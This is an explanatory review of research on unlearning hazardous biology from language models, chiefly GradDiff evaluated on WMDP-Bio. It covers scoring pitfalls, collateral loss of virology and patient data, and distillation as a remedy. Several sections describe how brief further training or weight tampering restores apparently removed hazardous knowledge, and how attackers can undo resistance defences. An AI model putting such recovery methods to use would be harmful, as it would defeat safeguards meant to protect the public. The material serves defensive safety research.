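A model's accuracy on a multiple-choice test can fall to the level of guessing for at least three reasons. The model may no longer know the answers. It may be too damaged to answer anything. Or it may know the answers but no longer connect them to the letters A, B, C and D. *Unlearners Can Lie* describes how lower accuracy on WMDP is usually taken to mean stronger unlearning, but that interpretation is right only in the first case.

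Li and colleagues' scoring software can hide a model's breakdown because it only compares the probabilities of the four answer letters. In *Mark, Don't Erase*, Lee, Han and Yun (2026) instead let the model write up to 64 tokens and looked for a letter near the start. They ran plain gradient ascent on Alibaba's open-weight model Qwen2.5-14B. High learning rates reduced the scores on both WMDP-Bio and MMLU's virology questions to 0%, while low ones had no effect.

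A model that wrote letters at random would score about 25%, so a score of 0% suggests that these models had stopped giving usable answers. With Li and colleagues' software, the same models would probably have scored about 25% and appeared to have unlearned successfully. Lee, Han and Yun tried only three learning rates, five to ten times apart, so they may have missed a better setting in between.

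A model's measured accuracy can also depend on how evaluators identify its answer. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (2025) describes two reasonable methods: take the most probable letter, or take the option whose full text is most probable. After further training, unlearned models regained their original accuracy when scored by letter, but not when scored by answer text.

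Another approach is to remove the answer choices, so that a model can't answer by ruling out implausible ones. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) used OpenAI's o3 model to pick out the WMDP-Bio questions that still make sense without choices.

Che and colleagues' GradDiff model scored 0.52 on MMLU, so it could still pick the letter of the right answer in many subjects. But the standard WMDP-Bio prompt labels the questions as biology, and GradDiff had trained the model to give biology text a low probability, so it might have failed any question that looked like biology. Its scores on MMLU's biology subjects would help settle this, but the published comparison gives only the overall score.

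### Do the scores predict more dangerous knowledge?

WMDP-Bio leaves out the most sensitive questions, so a low score is useful only if the model would fail those questions too. Li and colleagues had removed 122 biology questions from the benchmark as too sensitive to publish. They tested Zephyr-7B and Yi-34B on both the public and the withheld questions, before and after unlearning with CUT, a forerunner of RMU. On the public questions, accuracy fell from 65.5% to 29.3% for Zephyr-7B and from 76.3% to 30.9% for Yi-34B. Accuracy on the withheld questions was similar both before and after unlearning.

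This is good evidence that the forgetting extended beyond the published questions. It is weaker evidence against a small remainder of knowledge, because random guessing on 122 questions would usually score between about 17% and 33%. The withheld questions also came from the same project and had the same format, so any weakness of multiple-choice testing would affect both sets. The result is for CUT, which changes a model's internal activations, so it may not hold for GradDiff.

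Li and colleagues also tested whether the correct answers could still be recovered from inside the model. They trained simple classifiers to predict the correct letter from the activations at each layer, and these did only slightly better than guessing. CUT had therefore changed more than the last step, in which the model picks a letter. However, the knowledge could still have been present in a form that simple classifiers can't detect.

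In Che and colleagues' results, scores on WMDP-Bio had a correlation of 0.64 with scores on a separate biology test from the UK AI Security Institute. Squaring the correlation shows that differences in WMDP-Bio accuracy account for about 41% of the variation in the other test. A model could easily do badly on WMDP-Bio and better on a different test of dual-use biology.

Li and colleagues list several limits of their benchmark, WMDP. Many questions came from open-access papers that were probably in the models' training data, so a correct answer may reflect recall without understanding. The format also doesn't show whether a model would give helpful information to someone planning an attack. They warn that relying on WMDP alone could create a false sense of safety, and suggest testing open-ended conversations.

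### What models write without answer choices

Lee, Han and Yun ran a test of this kind in July 2026. They asked versions of Qwen2.5-14B the WMDP-Bio questions without the multiple-choice options and let each version answer in up to 256 tokens. A language model then labelled each response as correct, incorrect or a refusal.

Three language models also checked each response for actionable detail, meaning specific information that could help someone produce or enhance a biological hazard. A response counted as actionable if at least one of the three flagged it. The table gives percentages for the original model and for versions unlearned with RMU and NPO.

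| Test | Original model | RMU | NPO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| WMDP-Bio, multiple choice: correct | 79.2 | 22.9 | 44.8 |
| WMDP-Bio, free text: correct | 42.7 | 8.4 | 2.5 |
| WMDP-Bio, free text: actionable detail | 45.0 | 13.8 | 16.9 |
| The 142 most hazardous questions: actionable detail | 88.7 | 38.7 | 39.4 |
| MMLU virology, free text: correct | 34.3 | 24.7 | 5.4 |

Which method appears to have removed more knowledge depends on the question format. On multiple choice, the NPO model scored well above guessing and the RMU model did not. In free text, the NPO model gave fewer correct answers than the RMU model. The NPO model may still have been able to pick out correct answers that it could no longer produce. The multiple-choice figures for the unlearned models are averages over three runs and the free-text figures come from one run each, but this difference is unlikely to explain such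 a large reversal.

On the 142 most hazardous questions, the NPO model was right only 0.7% of the time, yet the judges found actionable detail in 39.4% of its responses. The judges saw the question and the response but not the correct answer, so some of that detail was probably false, and false instructions could waste an attacker's time. But a response can answer a narrow question incorrectly and still contain true information about the subject. The flagged share is therefore best read as a measure of how often the model still gives specific details, not of how much those details would help someone.

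Even so, it fell by roughly two thirds across the whole benchmark and by a little more than half on the most hazardous questions. These drops under RMU are smaller than a near-chance multiple-choice score would suggest.

### What this implies for GradDiff

Lee, Han and Yun didn't test GradDiff, so it isn't in that table. Its score would have depended on how badly it damaged the model.

The version Che and colleagues tested could barely write. A model that damaged would probably give few responses with actionable detail, but this would be poor evidence that the unlearning was selective, because the model would give few useful responses about anything.

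A gentler GradDiff run that kept the model fluent might behave more like NPO, which also lowers the probability of hazardous text but makes smaller updates as the model forgets. If so, the model would still include actionable detail in some of its wrong answers. This is a guess based on a related method, and checking it would require a free-text test of GradDiff on WMDP-Bio.

### How much ordinary biology goes too

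Even a method that removed exactly the knowledge WMDP-Bio tests would make a model less useful to some medical researchers. In the first version of the benchmark, 345 of the 1,520 questions were about viral vectors, which are modified viruses that can carry genes into cells. Li and colleagues acknowledge that research on viral vectors has large benefits for treatments such as gene therapy. They included the topic because they thought that giving the general public this information would have little value and might do harm.

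In practice, unlearning methods also remove knowledge that their developers want to keep. After CUT, Zephyr-7B's overall MMLU accuracy fell only from 58.5% to 57.0%, and its college biology accuracy only from 65.3% to 64.6%. But its virology accuracy fell from 52.4% to 22.9%, which is no better than guessing. Virology makes up only about 1% of MMLU, so the overall score hardly reflects this loss, and a developer has to check neighbouring subjects separately.

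Of the methods Li and colleagues compared, the most similar to GradDiff is Yao, Xu and Liu's LLMU, which includes gradient ascent and a KL term. LLMU removed far less hazardous knowledge than CUT and did more harm to college biology, though less to virology. Accuracy fell by only 6 points on WMDP-Bio, from 65.5% to 59.5%, but by 11 points on college biology and 12 on virology, so by these figures LLMU removed more ordinary biology than hazardous biology.

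In the free-text test by Lee, Han and Yun, RMU cut the share of correct virology answers from 34.3% to 24.7%, and NPO cut it to 5.4%. The original model was already unreliable, with about two thirds of its answers wrong. Neither unlearned model refused any of the questions, so a user who asked a legitimate medical question and got a wrong answer would have no sign that the developer had removed the subject.

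The same study offers a partial explanation. Lee, Han and Yun recorded the model's internal activations, a list of 5,120 numbers, just before it answered each question. They reduced each list to the two combinations of numbers that varied most and plotted each question as a point. The region they drew around 90% of the WMDP-Bio questions also contained 43% of the harmless virology questions.

If the model represents hazardous and harmless questions in much the same way, a change that affects its answers to one group will tend to affect the other. But the map discards most of the information by compressing 5,120 dimensions into two, so groups that overlap on it may be easy to separate in the full space. The researchers also made these maps from versions of the model they had trained to refuse hazardous questions, and the overlap could be different in the model without that training.

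Researchers have started to call losses of this kind "knowledge holes". *Exploring and Bridging Knowledge Holes in Unlearned Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) defines one as an unintended loss of ability on harmless inputs that the model represents similarly to the forget set. In *Probing Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs*, Ko, Just and colleagues (2025) generated test questions to look for holes, both close to the unlearned content and further away. In the worst case, unlearned models gave irrelevant or nonsensical responses to 98.7% of the questions, all of which the original model could answer. Because the procedure searched for failures, that figure is a poor estimate of how often an ordinary user would run into one. The result still shows that standard benchmarks can miss a lot of damage.

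### Forgetting some patients and losing others

The most direct evidence about GradDiff and medicine comes from patient records. In *AMNESIA*, Davoudi, Iranmanesh and colleagues (2026) generated eight questions and answers about each of 8,820 anonymised patient notes from published case reports. They trained Llama 3-8B on the notes and most of the questions, then tried to make it forget some of the patients. The forget set was either randomly selected patients or a group with the same kind of disease, such as cancer. All the other patients formed the retain set.

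They gave the forget and retain losses equal weight (β = 1) and let GradDiff change only one of the model's layers, to limit the damage. Their utility score runs from 0 to 1 and combines several comparisons between the model's answers and the correct ones.

When the forgotten patients shared a disease, GradDiff's utility for the remaining patients with that disease fell to nearly zero. For patients with other diseases, it was about 0.50 to 0.77. Davoudi and colleagues conclude that GradDiff had targeted the disease instead of breaking the whole model. From a patient's point of view, that is still a failure, because the aim was to remove information about certain people, and the model also lost information about others with the same disease.

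RMU and SimNPO, a variant of NPO, were less destructive. The forget set contained only cancer patients. As it grew from 5% to 25% of all patients, utility for the remaining cancer patients fell from about 0.83 to 0.37 with both methods, while utility for everyone else stayed above about 0.90.

GradDiff leaked little information about forgotten patients in tests by Davoudi and colleagues, but this is weak evidence that it is the safest method, because most of its answers just repeated one token. The tests measured how many disease-related terms from a forgotten patient's record reappeared in the model's answers. When the forget set was 5% of patients, all with cancer, the rate on factual questions was 0.5% for GradDiff and 13.9% for RMU. However, 76.2% of GradDiff's answers to those questions repeated a single token, compared with 0.3% of RMU's. For patients with infectious or immune diseases,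 all of GradDiff's answers did.

When patients were selected at random, GradDiff went abruptly from doing too little to doing too much as the forget set grew. With 5% of patients in the forget set, it leaked 14.3% of the terms on factual questions, the same as RMU and SimNPO, which had barely forgotten anything. With 25%, it leaked nothing, but all its answers were repeated tokens. The leakage at 5% suggests that GradDiff had forgotten very little, although Davoudi and colleagues describe it as balancing forgetting and utility on the smaller random sets.

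As with TOFU's fictional authors, the model had learned about these patients shortly before unlearning began, and the researchers had a complete list of the records. Both conditions should have made selective forgetting easier than it would be for hazardous biology.

### Private details and false facts

Xu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *From Learning to Unlearning*, tested GradDiff on LLaVA-Med, a medical model that answers questions about images. In one task, the model had to forget invented personal details, such as names and addresses, that the researchers had added to radiology questions. In the other, it had to forget wrong or outdated answers about skin conditions. They scored the model's answers with ROUGE, which measures word overlap with the reference answers and is given here as a percentage. "Before training" means before the model had seen any forget or retain examples.

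| Task and questions | Before training | After training | After GradDiff |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Private details: forget set | 19.4 | 71.1 | 44.3 |
| Private details: retain set | 8.0 | 77.2 | 76.9 |
| Private details: new test questions | 8.0 | 73.1 | 72.8 |
| False facts: forget set | 32.1 | 48.6 | 16.1 |
| False facts: retain set | 35.4 | 58.5 | 27.6 |
| False facts: new test questions | 35.8 | 42.1 | 15.2 |

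On private details, GradDiff removed about half of what the model had learned from the forget set and left the rest of its answers almost unchanged. But on false facts, scores on the forget, retain and test questions all fell below their levels before training, so the model had lost more than the training had taught it.

Xu and colleagues attribute the difference to the greater variety of images and subjects in the second task. It may also depend on how closely the unwanted material resembles the rest. A model can forget a patient's address and still read an X-ray because the two are unrelated, but a wrong diagnosis uses the same vocabulary and concepts as a right one. Hazardous biology is more like the wrong diagnosis, because understanding it mostly requires ordinary science.

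The comparison is limited because the two tasks used different data and training settings, and a correct answer can score low on ROUGE if it uses different words. Gradient ascent alone barely changed the model in the second task, with scores of 48.1 on the forget set and 58.4 on the retain set, so the settings clearly had a large effect on how much each method changed the model.

### Would biology text make a better retain set?

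An obvious remedy is to replace Wikitext with harmless biology and medicine, so that the retain loss covers the knowledge most at risk. Li and colleagues suggest this, and they released their unused set of general biology papers so that others could try it. They blame Wikitext for CUT's loss of virology because encyclopedia articles couldn't teach the model which biology to keep.

Many researchers have kept Wikitext anyway. *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025) describes the biology retain set but trains on Wikitext. *CRISP* (2025), which introduces a different unlearning method, uses general biology from PubMed but tests what the model has kept with high-school and college biology questions. CUT left college biology scores almost intact while virology scores fell to chance, so these questions could miss the most likely damage.

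Lee, Han and Yun's own method trains a model to refuse hazardous questions while keeping the knowledge. For cybersecurity, they added harmless security text to the retain material because harmless and hazardous security knowledge are so close that the model would otherwise refuse too much. For biology, they used general text from Wikitext, ordinary chat and school-level science questions. The resulting model refused 30.1% of harmless virology questions in the free-text test, which suggests that the retain material might have needed harmless biology text too.

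Evidence is mixed on whether GradDiff spares related knowledge when the retain set covers it. When Peleg and colleagues made a model forget the Challenger disaster, GradDiff did much better with a new training set whose retain text included closely related questions. But in Davoudi and colleagues' experiment, the model lost nearly everything about other patients with the same disease, even though they were in the retain set. When the cancer forget set contained 5% of patients, the retain set contained more than 2,200 other cancer patients.

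Closely matched retain examples don't guarantee success with other methods either. *RepSelect* (2026) tested unlearning on harmful responses from BeaverTails, a dataset of prompts and responses that isn't about biology. For each forget example, the researchers wrote a nearly identical retain example that reversed the harmful idea. Existing methods still did worse than the paper's own method, which didn't train on those retain examples. The safe responses already in BeaverTails worked about as well as the specially written ones.

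The keyword filter that keeps hazardous material out of Li and colleagues' biology retain set probably also removes much of the harmless virology that most needs protection. To protect that knowledge, a retain set would need papers close to the boundary between harmless and hazardous research, and experts would have to classify each one.

Changing the forget set may help as much. *RepSelect* reports that adding harmless context around hazardous facts made unlearning more disruptive, as one would expect, since gradient ascent acts on every token.

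*LLM Unlearning Without an Expert Curated Dataset* (2025) gives an example of how much the forget text can matter, using representation rerouting (RR), the method with the highest unlearning score in Che and colleagues' comparison. Researchers had language models write textbook-style passages on the hazardous topics, then used them as the forget set for a Mistral model:

| Forget text | WMDP-Bio | MMLU biology | MMLU medicine |
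| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (original model) | 67.5% | 72.9% | 57.8% |
| Written by GPT-4o mini | 31.8% | 56.7% | 46.8% |
| Written by the Mistral model itself | 27.2% | 66.7% | 53.2% |

Unlearning with the model's own text removed more hazardous biology and preserved more ordinary biology and medicine. Even this version lost 4.6 points on medicine, although it used a method that had done far less damage than GradDiff in the main comparison.

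Harmless biology is therefore worth including in a retain set for GradDiff, probably alongside general text and conversations. But it is doubtful that better retain text would be enough, because GradDiff failed in the patient-record experiment even with thousands of closely related examples in the retain set.

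## How easily does the knowledge come back?

A short period of further training can bring back most of the knowledge. In the main comparison, such training restored 93% of the WMDP-Bio accuracy that the GradDiff model had lost. Tests designed to rule out the model learning the material anew suggest that GradDiff mostly hides what a model learned in pretraining and deletes little of it. Researchers have made the forgetting last longer by training a new model to copy the unlearned one, but this can take as many training steps as pretraining did.

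### Hiding knowledge and deleting it

A model may fail to answer a question because the answer is no longer in its weights, or because training, such as refusal training, has taught it not to produce an answer that is still there.

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, give a strict definition of deletion. Take a fact that nobody could guess, such as whether the World Health Organization dates from 1948 or 1949. Imagine two worlds, one for each date, in which a developer trains a model and then makes it forget the date. If the unlearning has deleted the fact, the final weights won't differ in any way that depends on the date. In information theory, this means that the mutual information between the unlearned weights and the answer is zero:

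I(U(θ); Y) = 0

Here θ is the model's weights before unlearning, U is the unlearning procedure and Y is the correct answer. The definition doesn't work for facts that a model could infer from the rest of its knowledge.

Nobody can check this condition directly in a large model, so researchers try to get the knowledge back. Searching for prompts that recover it is a weak test, because an untried prompt might succeed where the others failed. Simple classifiers applied to a model's activations can also miss knowledge. Deeb and Roger note that these classifiers do poorly on models unlearned with RMU, even though jailbreaks can still extract the answers.

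Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can change its weights by training it further. Developers haven't always tested for this. Che and colleagues point out that Meta's safety testing of Llama 2 and Llama 3 reportedly didn't include tampering with the models, although Meta was about to publish the weights.

*Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) gives a mathematical reason not to rely on outputs to judge whether a model has lost knowledge. It divides a model into a backbone, which builds up internal activations, and a decoder, which turns them into tokens. Changing the decoder can make the output reveal almost nothing about a fact, while the activations still contain a minimum amount of information about it that depends only on the backbone. GradDiff can change the backbone too, so the argument doesn't prove that GradDiff hides knowledge, but it does show that a model may still contain a fact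 that its outputs don't reveal.

### What further training did to the GradDiff model

Che and colleagues found that prompts had little effect on the GradDiff model, but tampering raised its WMDP-Bio accuracy to 0.67, compared with 0.70 before unlearning. They tampered with each model's weights or activations in six ways, and brief further training was especially effective. The table gives the best result from each kind of attack, and its last column gives the share of the lost accuracy that tampering restored.

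| Method | After unlearning | Best prompt | Best tampering | Share restored |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ELM | 0.24 | 0.38 | 0.71 | all |
| GradDiff | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.67 | 93% |
| RR | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.66 | 91% |
| RepNoise | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.65 | 88% |
| PB&J | 0.31 | 0.32 | 0.64 | 85% |
| RMU+LAT | 0.32 | 0.39 | 0.64 | 84% |
| RMU | 0.26 | 0.34 | 0.57 | 70% |
| TAR | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.36 | 19% |

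GradDiff ranked as the safest of the eight methods when tested only with prompts, but as the second worst under tampering. Only TAR resisted tampering, but it also left the model unable to write.

Some of GradDiff's rebound could come from a general recovery of the model's abilities. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) describes a Zephyr-7B model that had collapsed under plain gradient ascent. Further training raised its accuracy on the forgotten subject by 17 points, but also raised its general accuracy from 26% to 55%. Because the training had partly restored the model's general ability, the 17-point rise was poor evidence that gradient ascent had targeted the subject.

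Che and colleagues' GradDiff model was less broken than that, at least on multiple choice. It still scored 0.52 on MMLU when its WMDP-Bio score was at chance, so the recovered ability was probably in large part specific to biology. The distinction hardly matters to a developer about to publish weights, because the repaired model can answer the questions either way, though it may still write badly.

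A more serious objection to tests of this kind is that further training on a subject might teach a model the answers afresh. In that case, a high score afterwards wouldn't show that the answers had been in the weights all along.

### Separating recovery from fresh learning

Deeb and Roger designed their test to address this objection. They make a model forget a set of facts that are unrelated to one another, retrain it on some of them, and test it only on the others.

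Juan Carlos I became king of Spain in 1975, and the arcade game Pac-Man came out in 1980. If a model that has unlearned both dates is retrained on the first and then gets the second right, the second must have survived in its weights, because nobody could work it out from the first. The retraining seems to undo a general tendency not to answer, which also brings back facts that weren't in the retraining data.

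As a check, the researchers gave the same retraining to a model that had never seen any of the facts, which were the birth years of invented people. Its accuracy on the held-out birth years never exceeded 31.2%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing.

They tested knowledge from pretraining with dates of historical events, MMLU subjects, and WMDP questions on biology and cybersecurity. Many WMDP questions overlap, so they cut the set from 3,260 to 785. They tested GradDiff (which they call GD), RMU, and a method that trains the model on wrong answers, mostly on Llama 3 8B. Their main results use only models that lost at most 5% of their accuracy on material the models were supposed to retain.

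They measure success with a recovery rate:

recovery rate = accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining ÷ accuracy of the original model after the same retraining

The recovery rate was at least 88% for all three methods on all three kinds of pretrained knowledge. If the original model scored 70%, for instance, the unlearned one would recover to at least about 62%. Even complete deletion wouldn't bring the rate to zero, because a model that had lost the facts would still score 25% by guessing, which is a recovery rate of 36% in this example.

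When Deeb and Roger removed the retain loss and allowed any drop in general ability, retraining still often restored the unlearned facts, so the retain loss was not what made them recoverable. Pure gradient ascent can therefore severely damage a model's general ability and still leave the targeted knowledge recoverable.

### Recently learned facts are different

GradDiff worked much better on facts learned in fine-tuning. Deeb and Roger trained a model on the invented birthdays, tried to remove them with unlearning, and retrained it on some of them. The recovery rate was below 35% for GradDiff but still high for RMU. If the original model could recall nearly all the birthdays, 35% is close to what guessing would produce, so GradDiff may have deleted most of them.

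An early version of the paper reported the opposite, that the facts came back, but its dataset listed some invented names twice with different birthdays. A reviewer's question led Deeb and Roger to the mistake, and the result changed when they fixed it.

They suspect that fine-tuning makes fairly shallow changes, which are easier to reverse. They tried only one dataset of this kind, but the result is a reason for caution about TOFU and the patient-record experiment, where the models had also learned the material shortly before unlearning. Even if forgetting lasts in those tests, it may not last for virology learned in pretraining.

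They also used GradDiff to check that their test can find knowledge they knew was there. First they taught a model the birthdays by changing only the first half of its layers, until it reached 98% accuracy. Then they ran GradDiff on only the second half, which left the birthdays intact in the first half. Accuracy still fell to 35% on the birthdays the model was supposed to forget, compared with 82% on those it was supposed to keep. Retraining quickly raised the 35% to 83%. It had taken many attempts to get GradDiff to hide the facts this selectively.

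The test can still miss hidden knowledge. If a method hid each fact in a separate part of the network, uncovering some facts might not uncover the rest. The test also doesn't suit broad skills such as programming, which don't divide into independent facts.

A reader of Roger's companion post, *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM weights*, worried that the test might be too strict. Even if someone removed everything about Harry Potter from a model and nothing else, the removal might leave a gap that matched the missing knowledge, and a little training on some Potter facts might let the model fill in the others. Roger replied that removal so easy to reverse wouldn't protect anyone, because an attacker could reverse it too. That seems right for open-weight models, whether or not such removal counts as deletion. He judged current methods to be "much closer to refusal training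 than to information removal".

Later work on hazardous biology supports him. In *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* (2026), no tested method withstood further training. Training on harmless general text was enough to return models unlearned with existing methods to their original WMDP-Bio scores, and such text can't have taught them hazardous biology. Someone could therefore undo the unlearning by accident while adapting a model for an innocent purpose. The paper's own method takes little compute to reapply after each round of training, but only a developer who still controls the weights can do that.

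### Making the model hard to train

If further training restores the knowledge, a developer could try to make that training fail. Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026) studied this idea in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, and first measured how well existing methods resist further training.

One GradDiff model, based on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, started with an accuracy of 0.227 on WMDP-Bio. Further training under five settings, with three repeats of each, raised its average accuracy to about 0.62 in three of the settings, 0.57 in another and 0.44 in the gentlest. It generally took longer to recover than models treated with most of the other unlearning methods, possibly because a badly damaged model needs more repair, though the time varied a lot between repeats.

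TAR stayed at 0.36 in Che and colleagues' tests but exceeded 0.60 in four of the five settings here. Although the two studies used different versions of Llama, the gap is a reason to be careful with claims of resistance based on one set of attacks.

Rosati and colleagues then added a defence called SpecDef. It raises the curvature of the loss (how quickly its slopes change) so that a normal training step overshoots and breaks the model. In a few layers, SpecDef multiplies the strongest components of a weight matrix by a large number, then adds an extra layer that cancels the multiplication. The model's answers stay almost the same, but ordinary training no longer works.

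When Rosati and colleagues applied SpecDef to a Llama model unlearned with ELM, further training made the model collapse instead of recover. Accuracy ended at or below roughly the level of guessing, and perplexity at least doubled. They count a collapse as a success for the defender, which is reasonable because a broken model is of little use to an attacker.

However, SpecDef doesn't delete anything, and it blocks harmless training as well as harmful training. This is a drawback because many people choose open-weight models so that they can adapt them. Rosati and colleagues also prove that a knowledgeable attacker can restore normal training, though this makes the model larger, and that the same is true for a broad class of defences that slow training down. They recommend these defences against accidental loss of safeguards, but say the defences offer little protection against well-resourced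 attackers.

Three 2026 papers report that other methods reduce recovery, though each paper tested its own method. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* reports that its method kept WMDP-Bio accuracy at about 0.26 after further training, while a model unlearned with NPO rose from 0.26 to 0.51. *Not All Change Is Damage* adds a training stage after unlearning and finds less recovery, with a small loss of general ability. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* reports a smaller reduction in recovery, but the result is easier to trust because the paper uses Deeb and Roger's test and compares models that had initially forgotten equally well. RepNoise, an earlier method built to resist fine-tuning, failed when Deeb and Roger searched more thoroughly for a way to undo it.

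### Copying the unlearned model into a new one

The main attempt to make removal last uses distillation, which trains one model (the student) to reproduce the output probabilities of another (the teacher). Companies already use distillation to make smaller and cheaper versions of their models.

Lee and colleagues first tested whether unlearning that looks perfect from a model's outputs actually removes the knowledge. They pretrained one small model on English and Korean text and another, called the oracle, on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to match the oracle's probabilities on both languages until the two behaved almost identically. GradDiff is unlikely to produce a closer match to a model that never learned Korean.

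But when they trained both models on Korean, the formerly bilingual one relearned it much faster. A third model, which had started from random weights and copied the same oracle, relearned about as slowly as the oracle itself. The same thing happened with a model trained on arithmetic, where the skills to forget were multiplication and division. The models' outputs were nearly the same, so the difference came from the weights each had started from. This makes it doubtful that a better forget weight or retain set could make GradDiff's forgetting last.

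Their remedy, Unlearn-and-Distill, follows from this result:

1. Make the original model forget, using GradDiff or another method.
2. Create a new model of the same design with random weights.
3. Run both models on unlabelled pretraining text, and train the new one to match the unlearned one's probabilities, with KL divergence as the loss.
4. Publish the new model and keep the old one private.

GradDiff worked well as the first step in the language experiment. In every run, it raised the loss on Korean from 3.5 to more than 30, while the loss on English rose from 4.94 to at most 5.08. Another method, which aims for equal probabilities on all tokens, raised the Korean loss to about 12, so GradDiff made the model's Korean predictions far worse than uniform guessing.

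After unlearning with GradDiff alone, the model soon relearned Korean. A student model distilled from it relearned Korean much more slowly, and arithmetic showed the same pattern. Lee and colleagues tried three unlearning methods, and some of the distilled students relearned almost as slowly as a model trained without the unwanted material.

However, English and Korean are much easier to separate than hazardous and ordinary biology. Distillation also passes the teacher's faults on to the student. If Lee and colleagues had distilled the GradDiff model from the main comparison, the student would presumably have written just as badly.

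For hazardous biology, the researchers tested other unlearning methods on Gemma-2-2B, an open-weight Google model, and used a form of distillation that needs less compute. Distillation slowed relearning in every case, but MMLU accuracy fell by about 5 points on average, and the overall trade-off was no better than that of some existing methods. Nobody seems to have published a test of GradDiff followed by distillation on WMDP-Bio.

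### What distillation costs

In the full version, the student takes as many training steps as the original model took in pretraining. This gives up nearly all of the compute savings that make GradDiff attractive. The developer still saves labelling work, because they have to label only a small forget set and retain set.

Lee and colleagues' cheaper version, UNDO, starts from a damaged copy of the unlearned model. It changes each weight like this:

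new weight = (1 − m) × old weight + m × noise

The noise is a small random number, and m is a fraction that the developer chooses. With m = 0.6, an old weight of 0.50 and noise of 0.02, the new weight is 0.4 × 0.50 + 0.6 × 0.02 = 0.212. Distillation then repairs the damage. A larger m makes relearning slower but requires longer distillation.

At its strongest setting, UNDO matched the durability of retraining on perfectly filtered data with 60–80% as much computing. A commenter on Lee and colleagues' announcement of the work called the results underwhelming because about 30% of the computing achieved only half that durability. Lee and colleagues replied that a better distillation technique might be faster, and that a company already planning to distill its model would need little extra computing.

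In the biology test, the repair was too short for the model to recover fully. With m = 0.6, the language and arithmetic models had needed about 35% and 20% of their pretraining data to recover. Lee and colleagues could train Gemma-2-2B on only 0.015% of the amount used in pretraining. They therefore used m = 0.25, which lowered MMLU from 0.55 to 0.49. At m = 0.6, MMLU fell to 0.25, the level of guessing.

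### Why copying might leave the knowledge behind

Lee, the paper's lead author, offers an explanation in a later post, *Bitter Lessons from Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*. Because the same weights support many abilities, unlearning mostly leaves the structure behind an ability in place and cuts its connection to the output. A little training restores that connection. A student that starts from random weights is trained only on the teacher's outputs, so nothing in that training pushes it to build the structure behind an ability that never appears in those outputs.

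He connects this to research on subliminal learning, which found that a teacher model can pass on traits to a student model through seemingly unrelated data, but only if both started from the same weights. He describes his account as speculative.

Lee concludes that lasting removal after training may be impossible without a lot of compute, and that heavy damage to the weights is necessary but doesn't guarantee success. His experiments support the second claim better than the first. They show that matching outputs isn't enough, but they can't rule out a method that uses little compute and changes the weights in some other way.

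### Objections to distillation

The explanation assumes that the teacher's outputs don't reveal the withheld knowledge, but sometimes they do. Suppose a developer wants to keep the location of a company's secret data centre out of a student model, and removes every text that mentions it but keeps a harmless sentence about the company's other data centre. When the teacher predicts the location in that sentence, it may give a high probability to both places, and the student then learns both.

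Unlearning the teacher before distillation should keep the knowledge from passing to the student, but only if the unlearning is thorough. In one experiment, Lee and colleagues made a small model forget how to tell stories involving trees and then distilled it, and the student relearned the skill easily. Similar leaks are a serious possibility with hazardous biology, because it appears in similar contexts to harmless biology.

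The commenter who criticised the cost also doubted that the method differs much from filtering the training data. A model unlearned with RMU roughly produces noise on text that looks harmful and behaves normally otherwise. Distilling it would then be much like using a classifier to skip harmful text, and a developer could train that classifier on a small labelled sample too. Lee and colleagues replied that small differences in the teacher's probabilities on harmless text probably matter, though they hadn't run an experiment to settle this. They added that a developer can check an unlearned model's behaviour before distilling it.

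Even after complete deletion, a very capable model might work out the missing knowledge from related facts or look it up. Lee and colleagues expect that deletion would at least force the model to reason at greater length and more explicitly, which a monitoring system could catch. That helps a company that runs its own model, but not the developer of an open-weight one.

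## Which changes to the method reduce the damage?

Several changes to GradDiff preserve more general knowledge at the same level of forgetting. In one comparison on hazardous biology, the best variant lost 4 points of MMLU, almost matching RMU, while GradDiff lost 15. But the results on hazardous biology come mostly from multiple-choice tests, and researchers have tested some of the changes only on invented authors, news articles or novels.

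### A push that weakens as the model forgets

Gradient ascent keeps pushing a token's score down at nearly full strength after the model has forgotten it. NPO avoids this by comparing the model in training with the original. Let r be the probability that the model in training gives to a forget text, divided by the probability that the original model gives to it. NPO minimises the average of this loss over the forget set:

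(2 ÷ b) · ln(1 + r^b)

*Negative Preference Optimization* calls the positive number b "β", but it has nothing to do with GradDiff's forget weight. The loss can't fall below zero, so training can't lower it forever. Its gradient is the gradient ascent update multiplied by a factor w:

w = 2r^b ÷ (1 + r^b)

At the start r is 1, so w is 1 and the first step is the same as in gradient ascent. Then w shrinks as r falls. The table shows this for a one-token forget text, to which the original model gave a probability of 0.9. The push on the token's logit is 1 − p under gradient ascent and w(1 − p) under NPO.

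| Probability now (p) | Push under ascent | w at b = 1 | Push under NPO at b = 1 | w at b = 0.1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.9 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 1.00 |
| 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.67 | 0.37 | 0.97 |
| 0.09 | 0.91 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.89 |
| 0.009 | 0.99 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.77 |
| 0.0009 | 1.00 | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.67 |

At b = 1, the push rises at first and then almost vanishes. At b = 0.1, it barely weakens on a single token. As b approaches zero, NPO becomes gradient ascent. *Contrastive Representation Shaping for LLM Unlearning* (2026) notes the same about SimNPO, a variant that doesn't need the original model.

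The factor w shrinks faster for long texts because r is the product of the probability ratios of all their tokens. If the probability of each of 100 tokens halves, r is about 10⁻³⁰, and even at b = 0.1, w is only about 0.002. All the tokens in the text share this factor, so NPO also nearly stops lowering the probability of those the model hasn't forgotten yet.

When Llama-2-7B had to forget 20 of TOFU's invented authors, NPO with a retain loss was the only method tested that both passed the 0.05 threshold for forget quality and kept most of the model's utility. Raising the weight on the retain loss from 0 to 2 improved both forgetting and utility, but raising it to 5 made forgetting worse. The paper suggests that the retain loss preserves the sentence patterns of the answers while NPO removes the facts.

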